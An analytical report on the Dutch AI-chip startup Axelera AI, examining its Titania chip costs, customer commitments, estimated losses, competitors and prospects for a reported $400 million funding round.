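International Business Strategies, a consultancy, estimated in 2018 that designing a 5-nanometre chip would cost about $540 million. TSMC's 4-nanometre process is a refined version of its 5-nanometre one, so the estimate is a useful starting point for Titania's design cost. It assumes a large, complex chip and includes engineers' work, licensed circuit designs, software and prototypes.

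Axelera has probably spent much less on Titania. It had raised about $450 million by February 2026, and that money also had to pay for Metis, Europa and other expenses. Titania should be cheaper to design than the average chip because it repeats the same core 32 times in each chiplet and reuses ideas and software from earlier chips. The European DARE grant covers up to €61.6 million of the cost.

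The final steps before production are expensive, and Axelera has to pay for them before it can sell the chip. A full set of masks for a process this advanced costs more than $10 million, and a serious error can mean replacing many of them. Axelera also needs test equipment, prototype servers and engineers to adapt its software while the chip is in the factory.

The silicon may be a small part of Titania's total cost. In *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated that a finished 5-nanometre wafer sold for about $17,000. If each wafer produced 60 working chiplets, 10,000 Titania packages would need about 333 wafers, costing $5.7 million. Their 1.28 million GB of memory would cost another $12.8 million at a hypothetical $10 per GB. Prices have changed since 2020 and the number of chiplets per wafer is a guess, but even at three times the price, the wafers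 would cost far less than developing the chip.

This makes sales volume very important. If developing Titania cost $300 million, for example, Axelera would have to recover $30,000 per package if it sold 10,000 packages, but only $3,000 if it sold 100,000. Axelera says it has more than $300 million in confirmed commitments for Titania, though it receives no cash from them until customers pay.

A $400 million round could plausibly cover the remaining work on Titania and its first production run. But no source reports that the money is for Titania alone, and Axelera also has to pay for making and selling Europa, supporting its existing customers and starting work on the next chip.

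## Customers, orders and revenue

Axelera says investors are interested because of its commercial growth. It has published customer counts and the value of some deals, but no revenue figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has sold.

| Date | Figure from Axelera | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Pipeline above $100 million | Possible sales |
| February 2026 | 500th customer | Buyers that have received a product |
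| September 2026 | More than 600 customers | Buyers using its products |
| September 2026 | Supply contracts for AI factories worth tens of millions of dollars | Future deliveries to data centres |
| November 2026 | More than $300 million of "confirmed commitments" for Titania | Promised purchases of a future chip, on unknown terms |

The rise from $100 million to $300 million does not mean that sales tripled, because a pipeline and a commitment are different things.

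### From a trial card to revenue

Suppose a camera maker is considering Axelera's chips for a new model. It buys five trial cards for $2,000. If the trial goes well, it expects to need 20,000 modules at $150 each, or $3 million in total. The prices and quantities are invented.

| What the camera maker has done | What Axelera could report | Revenue so far |
|---|---|---|
| Received five trial cards | One customer | $2,000 |
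| Discussed buying 20,000 modules | $3 million in the pipeline | $2,000 |
| Signed a statement that it plans to buy them | A $3 million commitment | $2,000 |
| Placed a binding order for the first 5,000 | A $750,000 order | $2,000 |
| Received those 5,000 modules | $752,000 of recognised revenue | $752,000 |

A pipeline is the least reliable of the financial figures because each company decides which conversations to include. Many sales departments multiply each deal's value by its estimated chance of success. At 20%, this $3 million deal would add only $600,000 to the pipeline.

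"Commitment" has no fixed meaning in accounting and can describe either a contract with penalties or a non-binding letter. A binding order obliges the customer to pay, although chip contracts often let the customer postpone or cancel until some weeks before delivery.

Accountants recognise revenue when the customer takes control of the goods. Until then, they record a deposit as a liability rather than revenue. Investors can rely most on audited revenue that customers have already paid. For future sales, the best evidence is an order that a financially sound buyer cannot cancel.

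### More than 600 customers

Axelera shipped to its 500th customer around the time of the February round, according to *Axelera AI raises over $250M on global commercial growth* (Roos, 2026). These customers came from defence, manufacturing, retail, farming technology, robotics and security. IO+ reports that more than 600 customers were using its products by September.

The customer count has at least once included partners, which may resell Axelera's chips without using any themselves. *Introduction of Axelera AI* (Vieville, 2026), a May presentation by one of the company's sales directors, gave "500+ customers and partners".

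Accounts of earlier growth also differ. NL Times reported in February that the customer base had more than tripled in a year, while Dispatches Europe, a news site for expatriates, calculated that it had quintupled. The first figure implies fewer than 170 customers in early 2025, and the second about 100. Growth seems to have slowed since February. An increase from 500 to 600 customers in just under seven months is an annual rate of about 40%. Even if "more than 600" meant 699, the rate would be about 80%, well short of tripling.

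Slower growth in the number of customers would matter little if existing ones were buying much more, but the customer count doesn't measure how much each one buys. A laboratory with one card counts the same as a factory group with thousands. Axelera's Metis cards cost between €264.95 and €1,877.95 in online shops, according to Peddie. Sales to 600 customers would total about €159,000 if each had bought one of the cheapest cards, and about €113 million if each had bought a hundred of the most expensive.

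### AI factories and the Titania commitments

The supply contracts for AI factories (data centres built for AI) are probably firmer than the pipeline. IO+ reports that the contracts are worth tens of millions of dollars but does not name the buyers or give delivery dates.

ÆTHER, a European consortium that includes Axelera, is a possible large buyer. ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026) reported in July that the consortium was bidding in an EU tender for AI "gigafactories" and negotiating to buy two sites near Strasbourg. Axelera, SiPearl and the French server maker 2CRSi would supply the hardware. The sites would start with 42 megawatts of power and might eventually reach 400.

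Axelera's share of that hardware is unclear. The EU wants each gigafactory to have about 100,000 chips for training the most advanced models, but Axelera's chips only do inference. 2CRSi also works with AMD and Nvidia. ÆTHER plans to open its first site in 2027, before the first Titania deployments in early 2028, so it would have to begin with Europa or other companies' chips.

The $300 million for Titania is the largest figure and the hardest to judge. ServerNews described it as confirmed orders, which is stronger than Axelera's own word, "commitments". Nexithon Technologies notes that the customers and the terms for payment and cancellation are undisclosed. An investor would want to know:

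- how many customers there are, and whether any belong to the same consortium as Axelera;
- whether they can cancel, and what it would cost them;
- whether they have paid deposits;
- the price, quantity and delivery dates;
- what happens if Titania arrives late or runs more slowly than Axelera projected.

The customers can probably withdraw from these commitments under some conditions. They made them before Axelera had sent the design for manufacture, and more than a year before the first planned deliveries. A careful buyer would be unlikely to agree to pay for such a chip regardless of its final speed. If the commitments depend on Titania meeting its targets, they show demand for the chip Axelera has described, but they don't protect the company if the finished chip misses those targets.

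The sum could also come from very few buyers. At a hypothetical $10,000 per Titania package, $300 million would pay for 30,000 packages, enough for 3,750 AX8 servers. Those servers would draw about 19–23 megawatts, roughly half the initial power of the two ÆTHER sites. Nothing published links ÆTHER to the commitments, but a single project of that size could account for all of them. Losing the only large buyer would be a much bigger setback than losing one hospital group out of thirty, and could leave Titania without a market in its first year.

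Investors in the private round may already have found answers to these questions in the data room.

### What the annual accounts show

Axelera has not published its revenue or losses, and the Dutch business press does not appear to have reported them. Liza's company database entry, *Information about AXELERA AI*, draws on annual accounts filed with the Dutch chamber of commerce, KVK, up to 2024. It lists the company's equity (what it owns minus what it owes) but not its revenue.

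Equity does allow a rough estimate of the losses, because selling shares raises it and losing money lowers it:

loss ≈ equity at start of year + money from new shares − equity at end of year

The estimates below convert each funding round to euros at roughly the exchange rate at the time. They assume that investors bought only shares and paid in the year Axelera announced the round.

| Year | Equity at start | Announced round | Equity at end | Estimated loss |
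|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €8.6 million | About €27 million | €15.4 million | €20 million |
| 2023 | €15.4 million | About €21 million | €2.5 million | €34 million |
| 2024 | €2.5 million | About €63 million | €34.5 million | €31 million |

The estimate for 2023 is the least certain because part of that year's round may have been raised earlier. But equity fell by €12.9 million in 2023, so the loss was probably at least that large even if Axelera raised no new equity. Dutch accounting rules also let a company record some development spending as an asset. If Axelera did so, its losses would understate the cash it spent.

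Losses of €20–35 million a year are unsurprising for a company designing several chips. They are a poor guide to current sales, because Metis was not due to enter full production until the second half of 2024 and Europa did not go on sale until 2026. Spending has very likely risen since. The Dutch company had 124 full-time staff in 2024, according to Liza, and the whole group had more than 250 employees in May 2026, according to Vieville.

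The Belgian subsidiary reported a profit of €89,952 for 2024, according to Companyweb's *Information about Axelera Ai*. That was about 4% of its gross margin of €2.26 million, almost the same share as in the two previous years. Such a steady result usually means that a parent company pays its subsidiary's costs plus a small fixed mark-up, so the profit is not evidence that the group makes money.

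The Spanish government's start-up database estimates Axelera's revenue at $7.4 million in 2022 and $30.8 million in 2023. These figures are hard to believe, because Metis had not reached full production by then.

Axelera's accounts for 2025, due by the end of December 2026, may be the first to state a profit or loss. Small Dutch companies have to publish only a balance sheet, while medium-sized ones must add at least a shortened profit and loss account. A company generally moves up a category after exceeding the limits for its current one two years in a row, and Axelera's Dutch staff passed the limit of 50 in 2024. The 2025 accounts might still leave out revenue, because medium-sized companies can start the profit and loss account from the gross margin.

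### Cards, partners and distributors

Axelera sells Metis as small modules that plug into a device, larger cards for ordinary computers, and complete boards, according to Jon Peddie Research. Buyers negotiate the price of systems with Europa cards, but Peddie expects the first government tenders to make prices public.

Selling to a manufacturer takes time because its engineers have to test a card, adapt their software and design a product around it, and may then need safety approval, before they order in quantity. Many of the customers Axelera has added since early 2025 may therefore still be at the trial stage. Once a manufacturer's product is on the market, it can bring Axelera orders for years, because replacing the chip would mean repeating much of that work. IO+ says the company's next task on the way to a stock market listing is to turn first deployments into larger, repeat orders.

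Defence customers want an even longer relationship. Vieville promises them ten years of supply, chips that work from −40 to +85°C, and freedom from American arms-export rules. To supply them for ten years, Axelera will have to keep making Metis throughout or stockpile enough chips.

With about 250 employees, Axelera cannot give its 600 customers much individual help, so it relies on a network of partners that build its chips into finished products or install them. The network more than quadrupled in its first year, according to the company's announcement *Axelera AI More Than Quadruples Global Partner Accelerator Network in First Year* (2026). New networks start small, however, and the number of partners does not show how many chips they sell.

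Well-known server brands could help Axelera reach more customers. Le Monde Informatique's *Axelera AI lance une puce pour l'inférence IA* reports that Axelera has validated one Europa card, the Edge 232p, in one Dell system and one Supermicro server. HPE, Lenovo and Advantech are also among its partners. Validation means the card works reliably in that machine, which many corporate buyers require. It does not oblige Dell or Supermicro to buy any cards, and their salespeople can offer Nvidia's products to the same customer.

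In Japan, Axelera sells through Marubun, an electronics distributor that also helps customers with installation. Chief executive Del Maffeo wants to reach $100 million in revenue there within five years, according to IO+, which does not specify whether this is a yearly figure or a total. At online prices for Metis, that would mean selling roughly 45,000 to 320,000 cards, or more if large buyers got discounts. Japan's robot and factory-equipment makers could use that many only if several of them put Axelera's chips into products they make in volume.

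### Why large orders need more cash

A chip company pays its manufacturers months before its customers pay it. The money tied up in between is part of its working capital, and it can be estimated as follows:

cash tied up = (yearly production cost − yearly deposits) × months until payment ÷ 12

Axelera has to keep several kinds of card in stock for edge customers, because a small buyer won't wait four months for them to be made. If manufacturing takes four months, the cards spend another four in a warehouse, and customers pay two months after delivery, Axelera would be paid ten months after starting production. For a data-centre order, it could start production after signing a contract and ship the cards as soon as they were ready, which might shorten the wait for payment to seven months.

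The next table uses invented sales figures and assumes that production costs half the selling price.

| Invented case | Yearly sales | Production cost | Deposits | Months until payment | Cash tied up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cards from stock | $20 million | $10 million | None | 10 | $8.3 million |
| Data-centre orders | $300 million | $150 million | None | 7 | $87.5 million |
| Data-centre orders with a 30% deposit | $300 million | $150 million | $90 million | 7 | $35 million |

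Edge sales tie up 42 cents of cash per dollar, compared with 29 cents for data-centre sales, but the total is small and grows gradually. Axelera can also stop making a card that sells badly, and one customer's failure to pay does little damage. Data-centre orders need far more cash at once. If a buyer cancelled an order for $100 million of finished cards, Axelera would have spent $50 million on stock that loses value as newer chips arrive.

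The terms of the Titania commitments therefore affect how much money Axelera needs to raise. In this example, a 30% deposit would free $52.5 million, about an eighth of the proposed round. Binding orders from financially strong buyers would also make it easier for Axelera to borrow for production instead of selling more shares. Few banks would lend much against orders that customers could cancel freely.

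## Rivals and the market for AI chip investment

Axelera competes with Nvidia in both edge and data-centre chips, and with different specialists in each market. Most of the data-centre specialists raise more in a single round than the $400 million Axelera is reportedly seeking.

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, it earns $400 million about every 13 hours. Data centres brought in about 93% of the revenue.

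### At the edge

Nvidia's edge product is Jetson, a range of small computers with a main processor, a GPU and memory on one module. The most powerful, Jetson Thor, has 128 GB of memory and reads it at 273 GB per second, about a third faster than Europa, so in theory it could generate text about a third faster with the same language model.

On paper, Europa does more arithmetic per watt than Thor. SiMa.ai, an American edge-chip company, says its planned 1,000-TOPS, 60-watt chip would double Thor's performance at the same power (Hart, 2026, *SiMa.ai Bags $150M at $1.45B Valuation for Edge AI Chips*). That implies about 500 TOPS for Thor, or 8 per watt, compared with 14 for Europa. But Thor's 60 watts include its main processor, while Europa needs a separate host computer, and a host drawing 30 watts would eliminate the difference.

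For small jobs, Axelera also competes with hardware its customers already own. Intel, AMD and Qualcomm build neural processing units (NPUs), circuits for AI calculations, into many ordinary processors. Microsoft requires Copilot+ laptops to have an NPU capable of at least 40 TOPS. At 12% of its peak speed, the share Metis reaches in Axelera's ResNet-50 figure, a 40-TOPS NPU could run the object-detection model YOLOv8s on about five cameras at 30 frames per second. Axelera says Metis runs the model at 653 images per second, enough for 21 cameras. A Metis card is therefore more likely to appeal to a factory with twenty cameras than to a shop with three.

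Hailo, an Israeli company, is the most worrying precedent for Axelera's edge business. Its Hailo-8 chip processed more images than Metis in Covision Lab's ResNet-50 test and ran more of the twelve models. Hailo had raised over $350 million and been valued at over $1 billion, but it struggled to earn significant revenue, according to Globes' *Microchip buys Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo* (2026). In June 2026 it cut half its staff, and one shareholder, Delek Automotive Systems, said it would write off most of its investment (Globes' *Hailo lays off 50% of workforce* (2026)).

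The American chipmaker Microchip Technology agreed to buy Hailo the following month and expected to complete the purchase by 30 September, according to ServerNews' *Microchip приобрела столкнувшийся с проблемами ИИ-стартап Hailo* (2026). Microchip did not disclose the price, but sources quoted in Globes' *US chipmaker in advanced talks to buy Hailo* (2026) put it at tens of millions of dollars, which would be less than 30% of what Hailo had raised.

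Investors are still funding edge chips. Two months after the Hailo agreement, SiMa.ai raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion, with J.P. Morgan and Fidelity among the new investors. According to *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge* (Dina, 2026), the company will spend the money on hardware due in 2028. Its current chip, Modalix, runs vision and language models on less than 10 watts, so it competes directly with Metis.

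### In the data centre

A company considering Titania could buy an air-cooled Nvidia server instead, and Nvidia keeps improving the memory systems its rivals criticise. In August 2026 it introduced NVHBM, a custom version of HBM. NVHBM moves some circuits from the base die, which connects each memory stack to the GPU, into the stack above it. Nvidia says this and other base-die changes can free as much as 30% of a GPU's surface for more computing circuits, according to *Euclyd raises $230M+ to develop chips for AI agents* (Deutscher, 2026).

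Nvidia can also afford to buy a rival's technology. In December 2025 it licensed the designs of Groq, an American maker of fast inference chips, and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion, nearly three times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq that September.

Cerebras builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps a model's weights in memory on the wafer. It can give a single user well over 1,000 tokens per second with some models, compared with 180 in Axelera's main Titania simulation. Cerebras already serves customers who want the highest speed, so Axelera would have to win customers on price and power use.

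D-Matrix has the design most like Axelera's. Deutscher explains that its chips do some calculations inside fast on-chip memory and send the rest to separate processing cores. Etched makes chips specifically for transformer models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* that the company had $1 billion in signed sales contracts by June 2026. That is more than three times the commitments Axelera reports for Titania.

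Nevada-based Positron is probably the best comparison for Titania. Its next chip, Asimov, also uses low-power memory to avoid HBM and expensive packaging, and Positron had not taped it out as of September. The company says its next systems use more than 90% of their memory bandwidth, slightly above the 88% Axelera reports for Europa. Evertiq's *Positron raises $875M to advance next-gen inference silicon* (2026) reports that Positron is installing more than 50 racks of its first system, Atlas, at Oracle's cloud business. Axelera has not announced a data-centre deployment of that size.

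SemiAnalysis Capital co-led Positron's round, and its chief executive, Dylan Patel, is joining Positron's board. Patel also founded SemiAnalysis, which runs InferenceX, the benchmark Axelera used for its claim of seven times the throughput per watt. The benchmark's public code makes bias easier to detect, but the connection is still relevant to anyone using InferenceX to compare Titania with Positron's chips.

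### Other European companies

Euclyd, also based in Eindhoven, was founded in 2024 and is developing an inference chip called Craftwerk. Its first test chip ran a complete language model in the lab, and the company plans full production in 2028, according to IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026). Euclyd is talking to four potential customers about early deliveries in 2027 and 2028, so Craftwerk could reach the market at about the same time as Titania.

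Euclyd's claim to be 100 times better than leading competitors still depends on a much newer manufacturing process. The test chip uses 4.1 picojoules to do one multiplication and one addition. Euclyd's planned rack would draw 125 kW for 32 packages, each doing about 8 quadrillion operations per second at medium precision. That allows at most about 1 picojoule for the same work, a quarter of the test chip's figure. Euclyd expects to achieve this reduction by moving from an 8-nanometre process to a 2-nanometre one.

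Fractile, in London, stacks custom memory and computing circuits on top of each other. It has no commercial product yet and plans its first chip for 2027, according to *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its valuation rose from roughly $1 billion in May to $7 billion in November. Reports differ on how firmly its most important customer, Anthropic, has committed. *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) described a deal to supply Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but in November the Financial Times reported only that Anthropic had expressed interest.

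VSORA, a French company founded in 2015, is working to deploy its Jotunn8 data-centre chip. In August 2026 the investment firm Ardian bought a minority stake for an undisclosed sum, alongside existing shareholders and new investors (Evertiq's *Ardian Semiconductor invests in French fabless firm VSORA* (2026)).

Openchip, in Barcelona, took part in the previous chip IPCEI, according to GTD, the engineering company that co-founded it. Openchip has about 350 engineers and a first chip, BER10, and has received €111 million in grants, the Catalan newspaper Ara reports. It still needed €35 million in loans from the Catalan government to continue its research while it looked for investors, and the Spanish state then agreed to become a shareholder. Its experience suggests that Axelera would still need to raise private money even if it received a large grant.

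### Is $400 million large or small?

The table compares recent financings. Openchip's entry adds up public support from several decisions, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Product stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras (US) | February 2026 | $1 billion | $23 billion | Systems on sale | Cerebras |
| SambaNova (US) | July 2026 | $1 billion | $11 billion | Systems on sale | Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round* |
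| Positron (US) | September 2026 | $875 million | $5 billion | First system deployed, next chip not taped out | Evertiq |
| Etched (US) | June 2026 | $800 million | Not given | Signed sales contracts | Stanciuc |
| Groq (US) | September 2025 | $750 million | $6.9 billion | Chips in use | Groq |
| Fractile (UK) | November 2026 | $720 million | $7 billion | Prototypes | Stanciuc |
| Etched (US) | August 2026 | $700 million | $21 billion | Signed sales contracts | Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* |
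| d-Matrix (US) | November 2025 | $275 million | $2 billion | First chip on sale | d-Matrix |
| Euclyd (Netherlands) | September 2026 | More than $230 million | Undisclosed | Working test chip | Deutscher |
| SiMa.ai (US) | September 2026 | $150 million | $1.45 billion | Edge chip on sale | Dina |
| VSORA (France) | August 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Deploying first chip | Evertiq |
| Openchip (Spain) | Up to mid-2026 | €111 million in grants, €35 million in loans, plus a state shareholding | Undisclosed | First chip available | Ara |

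A $400 million round would be very large for an edge-chip company, at more than two and a half times what SiMa.ai raised, but modest for a data-centre company. The median of the nine data-centre rounds with a published amount is $750 million, almost twice what Axelera is reportedly seeking.

Positron is again the most useful comparison, because its $875 million has to pay for much the same work that Axelera faces with Titania. Positron plans to tape out its chip, build a test data centre of more than 2 megawatts, secure memory supplies and start volume production. Axelera would have less than half as much money and also has to support Metis and Europa. The $400 million could still bring Titania to market, but it would leave less for a second attempt at the chip or for large stocks of memory.

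The table also gives an indication of Axelera's possible valuation. Six of the companies were valued at between $1.45 billion and $11 billion, and published figures imply that their investors received 9% to 18% of the shares. If Axelera sold a similar proportion for $400 million, its post-money valuation would be about $2.3 billion to $4.4 billion, at least twice the roughly $1 billion that the hints after February suggested. At a valuation of $1 billion before the investment, Axelera would have to sell 29% of the company, which is unusually large. Fractile's round shows that a big increase in valuation is plausible, but a smaller increase would be enough if the $400 million included loans.

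### Was February's round a record?

Axelera called its February round the largest investment ever in a European AI chip company, according to Dina. Peddie, in *Axelera secures $250M*, limited the claim to the EU, while Sterling described the round as one of the largest in Europe.

Axelera's funding appears to have been the largest investment in an EU AI chip company as of February. Whether it was the largest in all of Europe depends on what counts as an investment. Britain's Graphcore raised $222 million in December 2020. Axelera's total included debt and grants, so if these came to more than $28 million, Graphcore had raised more by selling shares in a single round.

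Axelera may no longer hold the record even within the EU, because Euclyd's round of "more than €200 million", announced in September, may have exceeded Axelera's €211 million. In Europe as a whole, Fractile's $720 million is well ahead of both. A $400 million round would make Axelera the clear EU leader again, but it would be little more than half the size of Fractile's.

After the February round, Peddie ranked Axelera 14th of 146 AI processor companies by money raised. Several companies in the table have raised far more since then.

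### Graphcore

Graphcore was founded in Bristol in 2016 and designed a processor that kept a model's data in memory on the chip. It raised about $700 million from investors including Microsoft, Sequoia and Samsung's venture arm, which later also invested in Axelera. The December 2020 round valued Graphcore at about $2.8 billion.

Graphcore reported revenue of only $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of $204.6 million for 2022. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank bought the company in July 2024 for an undisclosed price. Press reports put the price at around $600 million, which was less than investors had put into the company and about a fifth of its 2020 valuation.

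Graphcore struggled partly because customers had to adapt their programs to its software, while Nvidia's already worked with most models. Axelera faces the same problem, as the failures in Covision Lab's test showed. AI models also outgrew the memory on Graphcore's chips. Its second-generation processor had about 900 MB, but language models soon needed hundreds of gigabytes. Axelera has tried to avoid this by giving Titania a large external memory, though the next generation of models could again need something different.

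However, Graphcore put much of its effort into training, where Nvidia is hardest to replace because researchers constantly change their models. A company that only runs a finished model has less software to move to a new chip. Demand for inference is also much greater than in 2022, and Axelera already sells to more than 600 customers at the edge.

That customer base is some protection, but Hailo also sold edge chips and still ended in a cheap sale. Titania would also move Axelera closer to Graphcore's position, where a few large data-centre buyers decide whether the product succeeds.

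### How falling share prices reach private rounds

The PHLX index of chip shares lost about a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, what it would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow data-centre construction, as Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

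Demand for the chips themselves was still rising. Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year, although its results don't separate inference from training. The fall reflected doubts about future growth more than weak current sales.

Nobody trades Axelera's shares on an exchange, so its value does not fall automatically with the index. But investors in a private round usually start from what they expect the company to be worth when they can sell:

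value today = future sales × price per dollar of sales ÷ (1 + required return)^years

Listed companies provide the price per dollar of sales. Suppose investors expect a hypothetical chip company to reach $600 million in annual chip sales in four years.

| Invented case | Price per dollar of sales | Required yearly return | Post-money valuation | Share sold for $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
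| Before the fall | $8 | 30% | $1.68 billion | 24% |
| Listed prices fall by a quarter | $6 | 30% | $1.26 billion | 32% |
| Investors also want a higher return | $6 | 35% | $1.08 billion | 37% |

In the last case, the company loses more than a third of its value even though its expected sales have not changed. A weak market also makes it harder for a company to go public, and investors who expect to wait longer for their money will pay less now. If the wait grew from four years to five in the middle case, the valuation would fall to about $970 million.

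Some funds also limit how much of their money they can keep in private companies. Suppose a fund with a 10% limit holds $90 million of listed shares and $10 million of private ones. If its listed shares lose a quarter of their value, the private holdings rise to 12.9% of the fund, and it can't join a new private round until the market recovers or it sells some of those holdings. This matters for Axelera because investors that mainly buy listed shares have become important in large chip rounds, as *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026) points out. BlackRock, which invested in Axelera in February, also joined Fractile's round.

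Private companies' valuations had shown little sign of falling by the end of November. Fractile was discussing a valuation of $6.5 billion in August and announced one of $7 billion on 11 November, in the middle of the fall. On 30 November Nuvacore, a start-up designing data-centre processors, was finalising a round of more than $200 million at a valuation of close to $2.2 billion (Voltgrid News' *Nuvacore, Ex-Apple CPU Startup, Nears $2.2B Valuation With Arm Backing* (2026)).

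These deals are weaker evidence than they look because investors may have agreed on the prices weeks earlier, and companies rarely announce failed rounds. Axelera's talks became public after most of the decline, so its investors have more reason to ask for a discount.

### Investors with other motives

Strategic investors are companies that want more than a return on their shares, so they may care less about the stock market. Samsung can gain manufacturing orders from a chip company it invests in. Arm, which is investing in Nuvacore, earns money when other companies use its processor designs. The British government was trying to reduce its reliance on foreign technology when its Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank joined Fractile's round, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026).

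Axelera has both kinds of shareholder, so it is better protected from a falling market than a start-up that depends on ordinary venture funds. But public investors are unlikely to fund the whole round. Invest-NL contributed €20 million in February, about 6% of what Axelera now reportedly wants. Public funds normally invest on the same terms as private investors, so they would also pay a lower share price if private investors did.

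Samsung's reasons for investing in Axelera may also have changed. It makes Europa, but Axelera plans to have TSMC make Titania, so Samsung would get fewer orders from the new chip. Samsung made Euclyd's first test chip and helped lead its September round. The fund imec.xpand, another Axelera shareholder, also joined that round. Both could invest in Axelera again, but they now own part of a competitor in the same city.
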